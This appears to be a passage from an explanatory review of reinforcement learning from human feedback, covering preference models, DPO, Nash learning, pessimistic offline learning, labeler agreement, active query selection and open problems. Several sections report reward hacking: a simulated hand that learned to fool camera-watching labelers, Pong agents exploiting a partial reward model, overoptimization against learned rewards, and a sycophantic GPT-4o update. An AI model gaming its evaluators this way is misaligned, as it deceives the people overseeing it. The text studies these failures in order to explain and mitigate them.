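$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here σ is the segment, V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally. Moving toward the goal has zero regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, one point for the step and one for undoing it, so the second clip has a total regret of 4. If people prefer lower regret, the same logistic formula predicts that they choose the first clip 98% of the time.

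Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best in every state. Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons based on return can fail to identify such a reward, for instance in tasks where episodes vary in length.

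To see which model describes people better, the group taught participants a delivery game with known payoffs and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model fit these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. It also led to near-optimal policies more often when trained on roughly 20 to 90 preferences, though both models always did so with about 180 or more.

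The main objection to regret is practical, since computing it requires the optimal policy for a reward that the system is still learning. Knox's group approximates the optimal values using a library of policies prepared in advance, which is manageable in a grid world but harder elsewhere. Regret also assumes that labelers can recognize good behavior, which is doubtful for tasks they don't understand well. The models agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, as two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt do.

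### Wrong assumptions about the labeler

A system can also misjudge whether a person is trying to teach it. According to Kaufmann et al., Milli and Dragan found, both in theory and in experiments, that mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching always led to worse results than mistaking teaching for ordinary behavior. A plausible reason is that the system then treats accidental details as deliberate signals. It therefore seems safer to assume that a person isn't teaching when their intent is unclear.

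Other mistakes vary in how much harm they do. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found in 2021 that assuming the wrong choice set can badly damage learning or do no harm, depending on how it is wrong. For learning from demonstrations, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that assuming perfectly optimal people is not robust to any misspecification, while the exponential choice model is robust to a fairly wide range. This is a decent argument for keeping the standard model even though nobody believes it is exactly right.

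### When preferences go in circles

Suppose people prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. This can happen even if each person is consistent. For example, three labelers would produce these numbers if one ranked the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single score can represent their preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a fifty-fifty split for each pair. An agent trained on that reward can choose A every time without losing any reward, although people prefer C to A.

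Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a game. Two policies each propose an option, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its proposal. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing its strategy alone. Always proposing A fails, because an opponent can propose C and win two times in three. The solution is to propose each option a third of the time. Against an opponent who always proposes A, that mixture wins with probability

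$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the terms are for proposing A, B and C, and identical proposals count as a tie. By symmetry, the mixture also wins half the time against B or C. If it proposed one option more often than the others, an opponent could exploit that.

According to Kaufmann et al., Yuanhao Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that finding such a policy reduces to finding a restricted Nash equilibrium in ordinary multi-agent RL. Rémi Munos and colleagues then studied a version that keeps the policy close to a starting policy, assuming known preference probabilities. This approach handles cycles properly, but it requires solving a game instead of maximizing one number, and some users may dislike a system that picks its answer partly at random. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often strong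 cycles occur in practice.

### Training the policy directly

Direct policy optimization skips the separate reward model. Its best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the usual goal in language-model training: earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model. For a prompt x, an answer y and a reference model π_ref, the policy that achieves this best is

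$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. (Papers on DPO usually write β for λ, but it isn't the rationality coefficient.) Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

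Any policy therefore implies a reward. The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison just as the extra 10 did earlier. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)}$$

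Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The policy then implies a preference probability of 0.80 at λ = 1 but only 0.53 at λ = 0.1, so with the smaller λ it has to move much further from the reference to match the same labels.

DPO is simpler than training two models, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry model and can't represent cyclic preferences. If every label for a pair favors the same answer, its loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' implied rewards widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. Later methods change some of these assumptions. Joey Hejna and colleagues, for example, developed a direct method that assumes preferences depend on regret.

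In the December 2023 version of the survey, Kaufmann and colleagues wrote that direct policy learning had been "practiced only rarely so far". In the 2024 version, they referred instead to "renewed interest". They presented direct policy optimization and adapted RL algorithms as the two main ways to learn a policy, and named half a dozen direct methods besides DPO.

### Why pessimism helps

Learning from a fixed dataset is risky when some options rarely appear. Suppose the true returns of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of B with C, and C wins it, which happens with probability 0.27 at β = 1. The best fit puts A about 1 above B, but it puts C as far above B as the model allows, because C has never lost. A policy that maximizes this reward picks C, the worst option, and another million comparisons of A with B would not change that.

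A pessimistic method scores each policy by its lowest value under any reward function that fits the data reasonably well, then selects the policy with the highest score. With B's reward fixed at 0, all plausible reward functions give A a reward close to 1, while some give C a reward well below 0, so the method selects A.

Banghua Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee in 2023. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with bounded weights, and that the agent knows how its actions change the environment. Given n comparisons of trajectories, the pessimistic policy's expected return then falls short of the best possible by at most

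$$K \, e^{2HR_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. H is the number of steps, R_max is the largest possible reward per step, and K depends on how well the data cover the behavior of a good policy. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and no method can guarantee a faster rate. Zhu's group also proved that, with comparisons of single actions, a policy that simply trusts the best-fitting reward can fail.

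The exponential factor makes the bound far too loose to estimate how many labels a project needs. With ten steps and rewards of up to 1, the factor is about 485 million. It arises because people almost always choose the better of two very different trajectories, so their answers reveal little about the size of the difference. In practice, the data need to cover good behavior, and a high predicted reward for behavior they don't cover deserves suspicion. In 2024 Zhu's group also found that ordinary fitting can push rewards toward infinity when the labels are very unbalanced. This is consistent with the guarantee, which assumes bounded rewards.

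### Open questions in the theory

Nearly all the guarantees that Kaufmann and colleagues review assume that rewards are bounded and that the true reward, or the true model of the labeler, is among the candidates the system considers. In their 2024 text, they name weakening such assumptions as a main challenge. The difficulty is doing so with algorithms that are practical to run. Some methods with good guarantees have to track a whole space of policies and eliminate the bad ones, or rely on an idealized subroutine that solves a hard optimization problem at each step. Kaufmann et al. thought both requirements might be avoided by Wang's reduction to ordinary RL and by a 2024 algorithm from Runzhe Wu and Wen Sun, which also limits how many comparisons it requests.

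RL researchers disagree about the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward can express any goal. The cycle of A, B and C is a simple test case. The expected reward of a mixture is the average of the three options' rewards, so it can never exceed that of the best single option. A scalar reward on the options therefore can't make the equal mixture strictly better than every alternative. Kaufmann et al. mention objectives that combine several rewards nonlinearly as one response, but these lose some of the simplicity that makes reward learning attractive.

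## What experiments show and which problems remain open

### Atari games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought RLHF to deep neural networks. In eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, the agent could not see the reward and learned only from people's choices between clips of one to two seconds. Most labelers were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They usually answered in three to five seconds, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

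Each task had a true reward, which the group used to score the trained agents. They compared agents trained from human labels with agents trained by ordinary RL on the true reward, and with agents trained from the labels of a simulated labeler that always picks the clip with more true reward. With 700 human labels, agents nearly matched ordinary RL on the robotics tasks. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than ordinary RL, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behavior that usually leads to reward later, which gives the agent more to learn from.

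Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels. Training on simulated labels came close to ordinary RL on Pong and Beam Rider but did not match it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human labels, the agent could not beat the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But training on human labels outperformed ordinary RL in the racing game Enduro. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score, whereas labelers rewarded any progress toward passing.

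The group also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. These results are good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence of how reliably it works, because each result with human labels comes from a single run.

OpenAI's 2017 blog post on this work also describes a failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball. The labelers rewarded this because they couldn't judge depth in a flat video. Adding lines to the scene to make depth visible fixed this case, but the fix depended on someone noticing the problem.

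A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to the comparisons. The agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and played two at a superhuman level, but some again exploited the learned reward.

### Why the reward model needs fresh labels

Christiano's group also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. The agents did much worse, even with the same number of labels. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and these agents maximized that part.

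Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried repeated updates on a much larger scale. Their agents lived in a simulated house, where people asked them questions and gave them instructions, such as to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. The agents first learned by imitating people. Raters then watched recordings and marked moments of progress or regress, about 14 per five-minute episode and 5.1 million in total. The group trained a reward model on these marks and used it to improve the agents by RL, while continuing some imitation learning. In live tests, the improved agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was more than 90% of the human success rate in the same role.

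The group ran the whole cycle twice for one task, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected 66,000 more episodes with that agent and repeated the training. Each round produced a better agent, and the second scored higher than people did. However, the second reward model had newer data and more than twice as much of it, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. The Pong result is better evidence that fresh labels help because the number of labels was fixed.

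### What agreement figures show

In early language-model projects, labelers often disagreed with the researchers who hired them. Kaufmann and colleagues collect agreement figures from three OpenAI projects, led by Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and Long Ouyang. The raw percentages are hard to compare because Ziegler's labelers chose among four options, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, while guessing between two options would produce 50%. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance.

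| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler | Researchers with each other | 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler | Researchers with labelers, sentiment task | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler | Researchers with labelers, summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon | Researchers with labelers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang | Labelers with each other | 73% | 0.45 |

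After correcting for chance, researchers agreed with each other about as well in Ziegler's study as in Stiennon's, but agreement between researchers and labelers was much higher in Stiennon's. Stiennon's group gave labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a way to ask questions, and these labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed among themselves. This suggests that careful management helps a lot, although the tasks also differed. Ouyang's figure was measured after a screening step that favored people who agreed with the researchers, so it probably overstates agreement among labelers in general.

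None of these figures measures accuracy. If every label independently matched a correct answer with the same probability, 73% agreement would imply that about 84% of labels are correct. But if labelers share a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, they can often agree on wrong answers. Low agreement can come from carelessness, options of nearly equal quality, or a real difference in values. Stiennon's group tried dropping low-confidence comparisons and found that this generally didn't improve the reward model.

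### The habit of simulating labelers

Many researchers avoid these complications by generating labels from a known reward. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) accept this as a cheap and consistent way to compare algorithms, but argue that it can't be the only test. For example, simulated labelers always answer at once, whereas in the 2017 experiments a robot's training progressed irregularly because one contractor didn't keep to the usual schedule.

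Simulating human feedback can also make the wrong method look best. Papers usually count how many labels a method needs, but a method that needs half as many saves no time if each label takes a person twice as long to give. Measuring that time requires studies with people.

Simulation is still common, even in Kaufmann's own work. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference. It ranks answers by speed within a group, such as those from one labeler, because some people are slower than others. It then trains the reward model to assign larger reward differences to the faster answers. In synthetic tests it matched the standard Bradley-Terry approach with 61% to 83% of the data, but those response times were simulated, and the control experiments used simulated episode returns. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also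 reports clear gains from response times on image-preference benchmarks. Response times cost almost nothing to collect, but the idea needs tests with labelers who get bored or distracted.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Christiano's group trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed. They then asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, since the answers should show which model is wrong.

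The way a system measures uncertainty affects which pairs it selects for comparison. Suppose all three models give clip A a 50% chance of winning against clip B. The average entropy of their predictions, a standard measure of unpredictability, is then 1 bit, the maximum. For another pair, the predictions are 90%, 90% and 10%, and the average entropy is only 0.47 bits. Maximizing entropy selects the first pair, even though the three predictions are identical, while maximizing the variance between predictions selects the second, where they differ.

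Close comparisons are also hard for people. In *DAPPER* (2025), a robot-skill study, participants called about 60% of very similar pairs indistinguishable. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, and every participant could tell the pairs apart once the difference was large enough.

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based selection usually beats random selection, which is sometimes competitive. In some of Christiano's tasks, choosing queries by disagreement made results worse. Active selection did better in a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), but the difference was only borderline statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05).

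Recent results are just as mixed. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), co-written by three of the survey's authors, uses uncertainty to choose queries about the current policy's behavior and clustering to remove near-duplicates. With the same number of queries, it beat earlier methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection clearly beat random selection for three reward-learning methods but not for two others, including the paper's own.

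In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection for language models. They repeatedly generated answers from the current model, labeled some pairs and trained on them by direct preference optimization. Each cycle took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random selection, and the resulting models were not consistently better. They suggest that a pretrained model's own answers are already so informative that a random sample is good enough. Their labels were cheap, though, because they came from AI judges. If each label needed an hour of a doctor's time, saving even a few might justify the extra computing. They also tested only one selection strategy, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

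Selection has done better where the candidates are more varied. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), models that score each step of a solution did significantly better when trained on 256,000 actively chosen examples from a pool of over a million than when trained on as many random ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) draws its answers from many different language models and favors pairs with a clear difference in quality, which is nearly the opposite of asking about toss-ups. A reasonable default is to start with random queries about the current policy's behavior and add active selection if labels are expensive and the pool is diverse.

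### Overoptimization

A policy trained hard against an imperfect reward model eventually finds behavior that the model scores too highly. Leo Gao and colleagues studied this in 2023 using a large reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the "true" score throughout training. The learned reward model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

Oh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2026. With a weak judge, their models often beat the starting model in over 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger judges led to milder trade-offs. Active selection did help one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed under random selection but kept its abilities under active selection.

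A reward model can also work for one policy and fail for another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained reward models alside a policy, then used the finished reward models to train new policies from scratch, and some of the new policies failed. The likely reason is that the labels covered what the original policy did as it learned, including its particular mistakes, and a new policy makes different ones. An agent that performs well at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that its reward model works in general.

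The survey's remedies are to collect new labels on the current policy's behavior, improve the reward model (for instance by combining several models), or constrain the policy. Constraints include penalizing distance from a starting policy and ignoring reward above a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism. It uses feedback to correct a flawed reward, and new policies trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic simulations. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps, which is sensible but implies that the corrected reward is safe to optimize only up to a point.

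### Tasks that people judge badly

More labels won't help if people can't tell good behavior from bad. The robot hand that only looked successful on camera is a simple case. Tom Hosking and colleagues found a more worrying one in 2024. When people compare answers from language models, they tend to favor assertive ones over factual ones, because checking facts takes time and outside sources. Flattery creates a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively agreeable. The company later said it believed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

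One remedy is to make judging easier. In 2022, Amelia Glaese and colleagues gave labelers a list of rules and asked about each one separately, so that a confident tone would be less likely to make up for a false claim. The same year, William Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to write critiques that point out flaws to human evaluators.

AI feedback goes further by using a model as the judge. In a well-known version that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks the better of two answers according to written principles. This is much cheaper than human labeling and easier to repeat, but the labels then depend on the model's judgment. In some of Oh and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 models both supplied the labels and scored the results. A high win rate in such a setup shows that the judge favors the trained model's answers, but not necessarily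 that those answers are better.

For some tasks, a program can check the result. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, largely on rewards for correct answers to math problems and code that passes tests. This avoids the bias toward assertive answers, because a confident wrong answer receives no reward. It also falls outside the survey's definition of RLHF, because a written rule supplies the reward. These checks can still miss errors, since code can pass every test and be wrong, and no program can check whether a reply to a grieving user is kind. DeepSeek still used preference-based reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

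### Correlations in place of causes

Reward models often learn to reward something that merely accompanies good behavior, as Jeremy Tien and colleagues showed in 2022. Suppose the kitchen light is on in most clips of a robot delivering coffee safely. A reward model could learn to reward the light, and it would still predict new labels well if the test clips had the same coincidence. The error would show up only when an agent trained with this reward model learned to turn on the light.

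Labelers can mark which parts of a scene matter, and developers can create examples where the coincidence doesn't hold. Abramson and colleagues altered about a third of their episodes, either by swapping the person's instruction for an unrelated one or by mixing up the agent's replies, and treated the altered episodes as bad behavior. A reward model that ignores the instruction can't get these examples right.

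Testing the reward model properly is harder. The usual method is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how it behaves, but a bad result could come from either the reward model or the policy training. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions directly. It first removes differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as a change of scale, then measures what remains. This works well on benchmarks with a known reward. Most real applications have no true reward to compare with, so developers still need to inspect the agent's behavior.

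### Whose preferences count

RLHF does not specify whose preferences to learn. Most systems pool everyone's labels and fit one reward, which can hide strong disagreement. Suppose 60% of labels favor answer A over answer B. At β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, a mild preference. It gives the same result whether everyone slightly prefers A, or 60% of people strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. In the second case, a compromise answer might be much better.

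In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues learned separate reward functions and combined them to find statements that people with different views could accept. Vivek Myers and colleagues used one reward model in 2021 to represent several groups at once. Both approaches need more data per person or group, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each one gets.

Response times could help distinguish weak preferences from divided ones, since a person with a strong view should answer quickly whichever side they are on. In its language-model experiments, *ResponseRank* instead measures strength by agreement between annotators. This is reasonable when disagreement is mostly noise, but when people want different things, it treats a deep division as a weak preference.

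### Psychological effects on labels

Reward learning usually assumes that people have stable preferences and that their answers reveal them. Psychologists have found that people often form preferences while answering, so the wording and order of the questions, and any earlier examples, can change what they answer. Labelers may also give more weight to the start and end of a video than to the middle. When tired, they sometimes choose the same option repeatedly.

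Designers can reduce some of these effects by randomizing the order, asking easier questions and letting labelers ask for clarification. Paying more seems less useful. Kaufmann et al. cite studies in which bonuses did not improve label quality and higher wages increased only the amount of work done. As of 2023, they knew of no study that had measured fatigue or response bias in RLHF, so most of the advice comes from survey research, where people answer a fixed list of questions. RLHF labelers may see hundreds of similar clips from an agent that keeps changing, so the size of these effects could be quite different.

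### Separating the policy from the reward model

In standard RLHF, the policy receives a reward for each action but no measure of how certain that reward is. A household robot that gets a reward of 2 for moving a vase will act the same way whether the owner has often approved of this or the reward model has little data on it. The system can ask questions, but a separate procedure chooses them, and the robot can't decide to stop and ask before it touches the vase.

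Kaufmann and colleagues suggest assistance games as a possible remedy. In an assistance game, the agent and the person share one goal, but only the person knows it, so the agent must act while uncertain about the goal. The agent can choose to ask, wait or watch as it would choose any other action, and doing so is worthwhile when the information justifies the delay. Direct policy optimization also removes the separate reward model, but it doesn't give the agent the ability to make this choice.

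Planning is computationally difficult because the agent has to consider many possible goals as well as many possible actions. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained a building assistant in Minecraft this way, and in a study with people it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a structure. Minecraft is far simpler than a home or an open-ended conversation. The method also needs a reasonable model of how people act, so it still relies on assumptions about human behavior, much as reward learning relies on assumptions about labelers.
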